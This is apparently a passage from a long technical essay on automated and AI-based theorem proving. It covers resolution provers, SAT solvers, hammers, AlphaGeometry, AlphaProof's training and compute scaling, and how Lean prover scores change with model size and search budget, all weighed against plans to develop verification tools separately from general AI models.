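Harmonic, a company whose prover Aristotle writes Lean proofs, has become the standard example of the optimistic view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* describes Aristotle's performance as limited, in principle, only by the computation available for trial-and-error training. That description omits the supply of suitable problems. If a fixed model keeps solving harder problems with each tenfold increase in search, separate development looks feasible. If its results level off and only a better general model raises them, the strong view is right.

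Axiom Math, a start-up valued at $1.6 billion, trained its own models for mathematics, which its chief executive, Carina Hong, says most verification start-ups have not done. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. This result doesn't show how much the specialised training contributed. A fair test would train an old or small base model heavily on Lean and compare it with a newer general model without that training, giving both the same amount of computation for search. A win for the old model would suggest that provers can develop separately from general models, while a loss that persisted as its training increased would suggest that they depend on them.

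Nine days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, Axiom extended the method to two large classes of number fields, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. The Lean code for the extension runs to about 1.33 million lines and takes three published theorems as axioms, so specialists still have to compare the formal versions of those theorems with the original papers. Nobody had independently reviewed the work when the site reported on it. The idea came through a general model and the remaining doubt concerns the translation into Lean, so the case can be used to support both versions of the opposing view. The weaker claim would lose much of its force if weak models with modest human checking translated whole theories as accurately as strong models do, and would gain force if errors fell only as general models improved.

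A translator starts from a text, but an engineer specifying a program often has only a rough idea of what it is for. Szegedy saw that this also prevents learning by practice, because a system given only an ordinary-language description gets no signal when it writes the wrong program. It therefore can't train itself as a prover can. If engineers wrote adequate specifications for large critical systems at an affordable cost with ordinary tools, that would show that a planner can manage without general models here. If their specifications kept missing important properties that strong general models caught, the planner would have to wait for those models.

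The last dispute is about whether work on formal proving improves general ability in turn. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, Harmonic's founders, expect skill in mathematics to transfer to science, engineering and other fields, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, an investor's account. In an interview with Scientific American, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI discussed how a system that writes complex proofs could help lead to artificial general intelligence. Companies have reasons to promise such transfer, but a researcher could measure it by training a model at length on Lean and then testing it on unrelated work, including the hacking and research tasks that worry a safety planner. A large gain would mean that funding provers speeds up the abilities the planner hoped to stay ahead of, while little or no gain would mean that it leaves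 general models about where they were.

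## Provers that use no language model

Programs that prove theorems are much older than language models, and their developers are still improving them. They show how much formal ability is possible without general models, which is F(G, s) at G = 0. They have settled problems about equations and large finite sets that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They do less well on the everyday theorems in Mathlib, and they depend on someone to pick the right lemmas.

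### Resolution and superposition

E and Vampire are automated provers for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". To prove a goal from a set of premises, they add the goal's negation, rewrite everything as clauses (statements joined by "or") and derive new clauses until two contradict each other.

Suppose the premises are that every multiple of four is even and that 12 is a multiple of four, and the goal is that 12 is even. With the goal negated, the clauses are:

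1. ¬Four(x) ∨ Even(x)
2. Four(12)
3. ¬Even(12)

The resolution rule takes one clause containing a statement and another containing its negation, cancels those two parts and joins whatever remains. Clause 1 contains Even(x) and clause 3 contains ¬Even(12), which match when x is 12. Cancelling them leaves ¬Four(12). Cancelling that against clause 2 leaves the empty clause, which is a contradiction, so 12 must be even.

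Superposition extends this method to equations by replacing equals with equals inside other clauses. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) gives an example with one premise, f(f(x)) = g(x). The term f(f(f(x))) simplifies in two ways. Replacing the inner pair of f's gives f(g(x)), and replacing the outer pair gives g(f(x)), so the program derives a new equation, f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

Superposition is complete for classical first-order logic, as *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) explains, so with unlimited time and memory it would prove every goal that follows from the premises. In practice, each new clause can combine with earlier ones, and there are soon too many for any computer to process. A prover's success depends mostly on how it chooses which clauses to combine next and which to discard. Developers usually write the rules for these choices by hand, although researchers trained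 neural networks to rank E's clauses before large language models existed. Vampire's rules are very good. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) reports that Vampire proved the most problems in every division of CASC-J12, a world championship for such programs.

### Two results in algebra

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The equational prover EQP proved that it is in October 1996, in a search of about eight days. The proof used a result by Steve Winker, who had shown in the early 1980s that it would be enough to find two elements C and D such that negating C + D gives the same result as negating C (McCune 1996, *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*). EQP assumed that no such pair exists and derived a contradiction. William McCune, who wrote EQP at Argonne National Laboratory, said in a report quoted by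 Mathesis Universalis (1997) that he made many runs and adjusted the search settings after looking at the output of each.

The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao proposed in 2024, is a much larger test. Its participants took 4,694 simple laws about a single operation, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and asked whether each law implies each of the others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants settled all of them in April 2025 and checked the answers in Lean.

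Mikoláš Janota then gave the same questions to Vampire with no human help on individual cases. Janota (2025) reports in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* that Vampire proved all of the roughly 8.17 million true implications, 99.97% of them under the shortest limit he set. It also refuted all but 1,062 of the 13.9 million false ones. His last run allowed ten minutes for each of the 1,090 questions still open and settled only 28.

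The leftover questions are hard because a refutation needs an operation that obeys one law and breaks the other. Sometimes the only such operations are infinite, and a search through finite ones can't find them. The project's hardest refutation took people several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause. SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 combine a SAT solver with procedures for arithmetic, arrays and equality. Suppose that a equals b or c, and that f(a) differs from both f(b) and f(c). The SAT part tries a = b. The equality procedure then derives f(a) = f(b), a contradiction, so the solver tries a = c, which fails in the same way. Since neither choice works, the statements can't all be true.

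A famous SAT proof concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that every colouring of the positive whole numbers in red and blue contains a triple that is all one colour. They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is red, and each triple two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 these are x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅, which requires at least one red number, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅, which requires at least one blue number. A colouring that avoids such triples exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts.

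The solvers split the problem into cases by fixing the colours of some numbers, then refuted each case, which took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, but Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another group repeated the work with a formally verified checker. Solving the cases took 508 days of processor time and checking them took 2,608, about five times as long. This result runs against the assumption in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan that checking a proof takes little computation compared with finding it.

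### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, combines a symbolic engine with a small neural network. The engine starts from the facts of a diagram and applies fixed rules about angles, lengths and ratios until it reaches the goal or can derive no new facts. Many olympiad problems also need an auxiliary point, such as the midpoint of a side, which the rules cannot supply. The network proposes one, and the engine resumes with the larger diagram.

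According to its developers, the engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and 25 with the network. The best earlier program had solved 10. The network is a language model in design, but the developers trained it from scratch on about 100 million synthetic examples, without textbooks or web pages. They produced the examples by drawing random diagrams and running the engine on them.

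This system is the best evidence in the older tradition for a planner who wants narrow provers, because its network supplies the step that requires an idea without relying on a general model. However, the method suits plane geometry unusually well. Random diagrams yield an endless supply of true and fairly natural theorems, and a few constructions cover most of the auxiliary points that proofs need. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, treats geometry systems as a separate case for similar reasons. Nobody has an equally good way to generate theorems for mathematics as a whole.

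### Hammers

Classical provers don't accept Lean as input. A tool called a hammer connects them to a proof assistant. The oldest hammer, Sledgehammer for the proof assistant Isabelle, dates from 2006. Lean had no general hammer until LeanHammer, which Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*.

A hammer first chooses a few dozen lemmas that look relevant to the goal, since the whole library is too large for the external prover to search. It then translates the goal and the lemmas into a simpler logic. Lean's types can depend on values, so the translator replaces a general lemma with copies for the particular types in the goal, and it cannot translate some goals. The external prover searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the hammer rebuilds the proof inside Lean.

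Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026), in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, explain how a new tool that connects Lean to Vampire rebuilds Vampire's proofs in Lean. They changed Vampire's output to record what each step substituted for the variables and which statements it cancelled. Lean turns each step into a small lemma, proves it with a general theorem about resolution, and chains the lemmas into a proof for the kernel to check.

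Their example is also relevant to the argument that proofs need ideas from broad training. The theorem states that in a group where every square commutes with every element, every commutator a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ does too. The handwritten proof depends on noticing that the commutator is a product of three squares, a², (a⁻¹b)² and (b⁻¹)². Vampire proves the theorem in a single call, with no hint.

Given ten seconds per theorem, the tool proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems (49%), and six tools together proved 124,854 (64%). However, Bodingbauer and Kovács gave every tool the lemmas used in the original proof, and finding those lemmas is much of the work of proving a theorem. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of lemma selection on 500 held-out Mathlib theorems. LeanHammer proved 16.9% with no lemma selection, 27.5% with a selector that uses hand-written rules, 33.3% with a trained selector,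 and 43.0% with the lemmas from the human proof.

The trained selector is itself a small language model. Zhu and colleagues built it from models for comparing pieces of ordinary text. The largest has 82 million parameters, and they trained it on Lean in under a week on one graphics card. The selector therefore depends on general pretraining, but the pretrained models are small enough that any planner could freeze them.

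### Scores on miniF2F

Recent systems have been tested on the 244 test problems of miniF2F without any language model. grind, Lean's strongest built-in tactic of this kind, solves 79. It tracks which terms are equal, applies lemmas whose patterns match terms it has already seen, and splits into cases. Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes each claim to Z3, solves 95 with an empty proof, according to Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*. One of those 95 is the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor. The Lean proof by Seed-Prover, a language-model prover from ByteDance, is more than a dozen lines long.

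To help Dafny, Bakšys and colleagues wrote 81 definitions and a library of lemmas, many of which they originally assumed as axioms. When they removed the definitions file, Dafny still solved 142 of the 201 problems it had solved across the test and validation sets.

VIALEAN does best, with 122. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) describes it as a search program that stores every proof state it reaches in a graph and merges identical states. It takes candidate steps in turn from different kinds of reasoning, so that rewriting, which generates many candidates, can't crowd out the rest. It looks a few steps ahead before committing and leaves the final details to Mathlib's tactics. The paper is a single-author preprint that gives only the total, with no experiment to show which of these features matters.

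| System | Language model | Score | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's grind | none | 32.4% | one run |
| Dafny, empty proofs | none | 38.9% | up to 4 runs of 30 seconds |
| VIALEAN | none | 50.0% | one attempt |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 32 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion parameters | 92.6% | 1,024 attempts |
| HILBERT | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 99.2% | hundreds of model calls on harder problems |
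| Seed-Prover | undisclosed size | 99.6% | no fixed total |

The Reaper-1 score comes from *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* reports the three scores below it and warns that the budgets and library versions differ too much for a strict ranking. Automation without a model has still clearly improved a great deal since an early Lean tactic scored 18.0%, and VIALEAN now beats HyperTree Proof Search, which reached 41.0% in 2022 with 64 attempts. But a model of 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, adds about 30 points to the best symbolic score, and larger learned systems solve almost the whole benchmark.

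Part of the progress made without language models comes from tactics that people have refined for years. VIALEAN relies on these tactics, so its score reflects that human work as well as its search.

### Where classical provers stop

A lemma that begins "for all x" covers infinitely many facts, and the solver has to pick the useful ones. Lean's grind picks instances that match terms it already has, so it can miss a proof that needs a new term, but a looser rule would produce too many irrelevant facts. *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine learning could improve grind's choices. Four models that predicted which case split to make did no better than chance. A learned filter and a short look-ahead did help when used only after grind had failed, but the look-ahead proved only five theorems that grind had missed.

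Induction is harder still. Direct induction fails to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, because knowing that one sum is a perfect square doesn't show that the next one is. The proof works once someone strengthens the claim to say that the sum is exactly n². To find such a proof, a prover must come up with a true statement stronger than its goal, and there are infinitely many candidates. Vampire has some support for induction, but Zhu and colleagues list induction, along with arithmetic, among the kinds of reasoning LeanHammer fails on.

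Long proofs need many inventions of this sort. Every clause that saturation derives is an intermediate lemma, but the program ranks these lemmas by crude measures such as length, so it may rank a key lemma low because it is long. Saturation also introduces no definitions that a mathematician would recognise as a new concept. People came up with both Winker's reduction of the Robbins problem and the infinite examples in the Equational Theories Project.

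None of this sets a fixed limit on what search can do, and miniF2F scores are still rising. But extra computation alone seems to help little. Janota's last ten-minute runs are the clearest example, and the improvements from grind to VIALEAN came mostly from better design.

### What people supply instead

Classical provers need no starting weights or training data from a general language model. People help at proof time by choosing lemmas and tuning settings. In the Equational Theories Project, one proof took Prover9 several hours with loosely chosen settings and 0.2 seconds with good ones. A planner could pay experts to do this work, though the cost would grow with every new field.

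General language models have also begun to help write these tools. Bodingbauer and Kovács used GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 for parts of their hammer, which runs without these models.

Classical provers still depend on outside help for their formal statements, and need more of it than language models do, because they can't read ordinary language. People wrote the miniF2F problems in Lean and translated them into Dafny, and the Pythagorean triples proof establishes the theorem only if its clauses encode the problem correctly. Experts make mistakes at this step. When a user leaves out a "for all", Prover9 applies it to the whole formula, even where parentheses suggest a smaller scope. Bolan and colleagues report that they made this mistake and obtained false proofs of the one implication about finite operations that their project never settled.

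## AlphaProof: a small network, a large search and a general model's translations

AlphaGeometry could train on random diagrams, but algebra, number theory and combinatorics have no comparable source of theorems. For these subjects, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which trained on human-written problems that a version of Gemini had translated into Lean. AlphaProof attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature* sixteen months later. AlphaProof is a useful case for the planner because its own network is small and narrow, while a general model did much of the surrounding work.

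### The network

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the current proof state, and its decoder writes candidate tactics. The network also estimates how promising a state is, which helps guide the search.

Training began with 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, whereas general models typically start from trillions of tokens on many subjects. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system, reports that the developers left out large-scale web text. The network learned by predicting the next token and by restoring passages cut out of a text.

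Next, the network learned to imitate Lean experts from 300,000 state-tactic pairs taken from Mathlib. Each pair contains the proof state at one point in a proof and the tactic the proof's author used there. In the theorem about even numbers, one pair would be the state with the goal `Even (a + b)` and the tactic `use m + n`. This stage lasted 500 training steps, compared with 3 million for the previous stage.

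The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network learned from its own successful proofs for another million steps. Mathlib pairs made up a tenth of the training data, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own attempts.

### Eighty million statements

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the developers fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof statements to prove. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the paper. That is about 80 statements per problem.

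Many of the translations were wrong. A short summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* on the DAIR.AI Academy site reports that Gemini translated 60% of a sample of olympiad problems correctly at the first attempt. It did better in algebra (81.3%) and number theory (76.9%), so it must have done much worse on the rest. The paper's supplement lists 50 olympiad problems that the developers used for such tests. If the percentages refer to that list, they fit 30 correct translations out of 50: 13 of 16 in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory, and only 7 of the other 21 problems, which are nearly all combinatorics.

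Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an independent analysis on a blog about AI and mathematics, argues that the errors didn't matter, because AlphaProof only needed a lot of problems stated in Lean. A problem from the 2020 olympiad shows why this is plausible. It gives four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

A translator that omitted the condition about the sum would produce a false statement, since a = b = c = d = 1 makes the left side 10. AlphaProof could still learn from the statement by disproving it.

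### Proving and disproving

In half of its attempts during the main training, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement by proving its negation. A translated statement that was false could therefore still give the network a valid proof to learn from.

A scheduling program chose which statement to attempt next and how much search to allow. It gave strong priority to statements classed as interesting, presumably those that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts. Statements that AlphaProof already proved reliably were a thousand times less likely to be selected, and those it had disproved were never selected again. The first attempt at a statement got 250 search steps. Each failure raised that limit by 17%, up to a maximum of 16,000 after about 27 failures. Early in training, AlphaProof therefore did little searching on problems that were far too hard for it, or on garbled ones that it could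 neither prove nor refute.

AlphaProof writes its proofs step by step, using a search like the one AlphaZero uses for chess. At each proof state the network proposes six tactics, and the program returns to the branches that look good or that it has hardly tried. The network proposes more tactics at states the program visits often.

Some tactics split a goal into several. Proving "A if and only if B", for example, requires proving that A implies B and that B implies A. AlphaProof rates such a split by its hardest part, as the notes on Schrittwieser's post explain, because proving the easy half doesn't help if the other half can't be proved.

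AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 inequality has just two steps. The first applies a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, with a, b, c and d serving as both the numbers and their weights, and obtains

aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

The second step passes the rest to `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with a few facts to combine, such as facts about the cubes of a − b and b − c. The network chose the theorem and the list of facts, and the tactic did the algebra. So AlphaProof's results, like VIALEAN's, rely partly on years of human work on Lean's tactics.

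### Training on a single problem

When a problem resists the search, AlphaProof can go on training on that problem alone, which its developers call test-time reinforcement learning. It works like this:

1. The system collects variants of the problem. Boulay, Moulin and Chai, in slides explaining the paper, list simplifications, generalisations and useful lemmas. For the 2020 inequality, one variant might have three numbers instead of four.
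2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants, starting with a small search budget that doubles after each failure.
3. The network learns from the proofs it finds, and becomes better at this family of problems.
4. The cycle repeats until AlphaProof solves the original problem or runs out of time.

Hubert and colleagues report millions of variants in their abstract. Google DeepMind calls them "self-generated", but according to the notes on Schrittwieser's post, a large language model rewords the problem thousands of times. If that model is a general one, AlphaProof depends on it for every problem it tackles this way.

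### The 2024 olympiad

For the contest, people translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. AlphaProof solved three of the other five, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

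Together the two systems earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

Four of AlphaProof's problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all pairs" with a certain property. A reader in Wieser's (2025) online thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, quotes the paper on the method. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Python available for calculations, wrote hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then had to prove or disprove the candidates.

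The answer to the second problem was the easiest of these to guess. The problem asks for which pairs of positive integers (a, b) the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows, and only (1, 1) works. The answer to the fifth problem was harder to guess. Lemmata asked o4-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, for 300 likely answers, and the correct one was not among them.

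Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to score AlphaProof's proofs, was struck by a "non-obvious construction" that he had thought beyond the state of the art. Lemmata gave a less favourable assessment. In the second problem, AlphaProof found the trick of looking at remainders after division by ab + 1 by itself, but o4-mini could write an informal proof once it had that trick as a hint. The sixth and hardest problem concerns functions that satisfy one of two equations for each pair of inputs. AlphaProof applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases, whereas a human solver would first prove general facts about such functions.

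Style hardly matters for verified software, because a proof by brute enumeration establishes that a program is correct as well as an elegant one does. Lemmata's criticism is more useful as a guess about which problems AlphaProof can solve at all. The two it failed seem to need a new way of organising the information, which long case analysis doesn't provide. Every solution to the third problem that Lemmata had seen uses some kind of invented bookkeeping, usually a diagram, to track an infinite sequence. The developers thought AlphaProof might be close to a single point of partial credit on that problem and let it run for an extra day, without success.

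The fifth problem asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters. Google DeepMind's team took more than a day to write it in Lean. A strategy for the snail has to be written as a function that takes the attempts so far and the monsters found, and returns the next path. People find strategies easy to think about, but Mathlib had no convenient way to express them.

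### What more computing bought

AlphaProof's scores at different computing budgets are some of the best evidence on the planner's question, because the general model behind the system stayed the same while the computing grew. Hubert and colleagues measured the budgets in hours of use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, so 12 TPU-hours could mean twelve chips running for an hour. The two smaller budgets covered only search, while the two larger ones also covered further training on variants of each problem. The problems came from PutnamBench and formal-IMO, a set of past olympiad problems in Lean.

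| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
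| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Increasing the compute budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, raised AlphaProof's olympiad scores by 28 percentage points in algebra, 37 in number theory and only 9 in combinatorics. Oddly, its Putnam geometry score falls when the budget rises from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days. The 39.5% geometry score is the same as the number theory score for the same budget, so it may be a copying error.

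Only the step from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours isolates the effect of search. This 360-fold increase in budget added almost 23 points in Olympiad number theory, about 2 in combinatorics, and practically nothing in Putnam linear algebra, where search with a fixed network had plateaued.

Further training raised the score again, with linear algebra rising by 11 points between 12 TPU-hours and 50 TPU-days, and by another 11 when the budget grew tenfold to 500 TPU-days. Part of the first gain may come from the extra computing, as the table has no run that spent 50 TPU-days on search alone. But the earlier 360-fold increase in search gives no reason to think that more search would have produced it. On linear algebra, a prover that kept learning from the kernel improved after a frozen one had stalled, without a better general model.

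The last tenfold increase in computing, though, added only about 5 points in olympiad algebra and number theory, and 2.7 in combinatorics. At that rate, combinatorics would need about 3 billion TPU-days per problem to reach the 38.6% that number theory scored in two minutes. A straight-line projection over so many tenfold increases is crude, but it does rule out reaching that score in combinatorics through computing alone at anything like present prices.

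Scores from a single run also depend partly on luck. In the thread that Wieser opened, a reader noticed that one of the paper's charts shows the second problem of 2024 as unsolved, although the paper includes AlphaProof's complete proof of it. Nobody in the thread explained the mismatch, but a separate benchmark run with a smaller budget than in the contest would explain it.

### Where AlphaProof relied on a general model

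AlphaProof's developers trained its network from scratch on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 started from Qwen3, a general model. AlphaProof's network therefore probably has little of the broad ability that worries safety planners, although training on that much data would still have given it some knowledge.

AlphaProof learned from human-written proofs in Mathlib and from proofs its own search found. Gemini supplied practice problems, but no solutions or reasoning to imitate.

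At proof time, AlphaProof used a general model to guess answers and, it seems, to write variants of the problem. The guessing is easy to replace, since a mathematician can suggest answers, and someone verifying a program already knows what to prove. The variants would be harder to replace because AlphaProof needs so many, and its scores at the two largest budgets depend on them. A simple program might produce some, for example by dropping a condition or fixing a variable's value, but they might be less useful.

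AlphaProof depended on Gemini most for its formal statements. People translated its contest problems into Lean, but they could not have written its 80 million training statements. They might have managed a smaller set. If an expert spent half an hour on each of the million source problems, the work would take 250 people a year and cost $25 million at $100,000 a person. The AI for Math Fund has already raised more than that. AlphaProof would then have had one careful statement per problem instead of 80 uneven ones, and it is unknown whether it would have learned as much from the smaller set.

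Once trained, AlphaProof no longer needs the translator, so a planner could freeze it and keep using it. But Lean and Mathlib would have to stay frozen too. In November 2025 a reader in the same thread copied one of the printed proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error, because Mathlib's developers had since rewritten the `field_simp` tactic. Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, pointed him to the older version. A prover that had learned the old tactics would keep making such mistakes until someone retrained it.

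An optimist can therefore say that the part of AlphaProof that finds proofs is small, has never seen the wider web, and learned mostly by practice. The general models it used date from 2024 and were far weaker than those Mozilla used on Firefox's security bugs in 2026. AlphaProof would still have reached silver-medal standard if general models had stopped improving at that point.

A pessimist can answer that practice works only with suitable problems. Without Gemini's translations, AlphaProof would have had only Mathlib and whatever people could formalise by hand. Lemmata expects that generating Lean statements at random would produce mostly trivialities, which is also Szegedy's objection to self-play in mathematics. Google DeepMind seems to have moved on from this approach. One participant in the thread understood that the company had used Gemini directly, without Lean, for the 2025 olympiad.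 He asked whether this meant that AlphaProof's approach lagged behind general models, but got no reply.

### If the translator had been weaker

The pessimist's case depends on how good the translator had to be, and some kinds of error did little damage. If a translation left out a condition, the statement was often false, and AlphaProof could disprove it. If a translation made the problem trivial, AlphaProof found an easy proof and the problem was rarely scheduled again. If a translation changed the problem into a different but sensible one, the new problem was as good for practice as the original, since the kernel checks the proof and nobody was going to use the theorem.

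The roughly 80 attempts to translate each problem are not independent. If they were, even a translator with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would almost certainly have produced at least one faithful statement per problem. But a model that hasn't learned to express a strategy or a colouring in Lean will probably fail in all 80, and AlphaProof will then never train on that kind of problem.

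Combinatorics may be an example. It is apparently the subject that Gemini translated worst, and it is the olympiad subject in which AlphaProof scored lowest. The poor translations could have caused the low scores by limiting AlphaProof's practice. Combinatorics may also be hard to handle in Lean for both translators and provers, as the snail problem suggests. A better translator would raise the scores a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

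Researchers could measure how much the prover depends on its translator by training the same small network several times, each time on translations from a newer general model, and testing each version on statements written by people. If the scores barely changed, an old translator would be enough. If they rose with each newer model, mainly in combinatorics, the translator would be limiting the prover, even though the translator writes no proofs.

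A weaker translator would also do more damage outside contest mathematics. Most olympiad problems use ideas that Mathlib already defines, such as integers, primes and functions, so a translator mostly has to combine existing definitions. A statement about a file system or a network protocol needs new definitions, and an error in one affects every statement that uses it. Boulay and colleagues note a similar limit in research mathematics, where AlphaProof cannot create "new rules", though they think it could be useful for proving lemmas.

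## Model size against search budget in Lean provers

AlphaProof combined a small network of 3 billion parameters with a very large search. If search can substitute for model size in provers generally, models could stay small and make more attempts instead. Open Lean provers are a good test of this because their developers publish scores for several model sizes at several search budgets. Most of these provers write a whole proof at a time, so the budget is the number of attempts, k, and the score is pass@k.

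### What more attempts can buy

If a prover has a chance p of proving a theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of proving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose that p is 0.1 for half the problems in a benchmark and 0.0001 for the other half:

| Attempts | Easier half solved | Harder half solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 32 | 97% | 0.3% | 48% |
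| 1,024 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 56% | 78% |

The first 32 attempts solve nearly all of the easier half of the problems, while the harder half takes thousands more. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero, more attempts don't help. This can happen when a proof needs an idea the model never produces or is longer than the model can write. Failed attempts alone aren't enough to tell whether p is zero or just very small, since p could still be about 1 in 3,000 after 8,192 failures.

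Two provers can also do almost equally well with one attempt per problem but differ when given many. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kimina-Prover Preview, a 2025 prover with 72 billion parameters (72B), proved 52.9% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt, while a 7B model trained to imitate it proved 52.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the larger model reached 77.9% and the smaller one 70.8%. Their average chance of success per attempt was almost the same, but the larger model must have had some chance on more of the problems.

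On harder problems, extra attempts may soon stop helping a small model. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) ran an 8B version of Kimina-Prover on the 660 problems of PutnamBench. It solved 10 problems with 64 attempts, and the same number with 128 and 256.

Attempts also vary in how much computing they use. The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write Lean code directly, which takes 443 tokens on average, or reason in ordinary language first, which takes 4,489. It scored 75.0% on miniF2F with 8,192 short attempts and 75.6% with 32 long ones. The long attempts used about a twenty-fifth as many tokens in total, so this small model gained far more from longer reasoning than from more attempts.

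### Provers before 2025

Scores from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, and they are only roughly comparable with newer ones because developers have since corrected some of miniF2F's statements. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-f at 36.6%, a few points below Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Both systems proved theorems step by step and ran 64 searches per problem.

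Increasing model size alone did little to improve scores in those years. With the same search budget, the 7B version of Llemma, an open model trained on mathematical text, scored 26.2%, and the 34B version scored 25.8%.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 was also a 7B model, and Xin and colleagues pushed its search budget further than most. It scored 51.6% with 128 attempts and 60.2% with 102,400, so 800 times as many attempts added less than nine points. They also tried a tree search that cuts a failed proof at the first error and lets the model continue from the last correct line, which reached 63.5% with 204,800 attempts. Fine-tuning on Lean proofs helped much more, raising the base model's score at 128 attempts from 29.7% to 50.4%.

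### Splitting, synthetic problems and repair

The provers of 2025 improved on this mainly through better training, using three techniques.

To develop DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues split hard theorems into lemmas, which DeepSeek-V3 chose and a 7B prover proved. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the lemmas as a Lean sketch, a list of intermediate claims with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the 7B prover could assume the earlier claims when proving a later one. The team collected only hundreds of the resulting proofs, but used them to start the training in reasoning. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, close to the 91.0% of the finished 671B prover. Both figures come from problems that the developers used in training, so they are weak evidence of performance on new ones.

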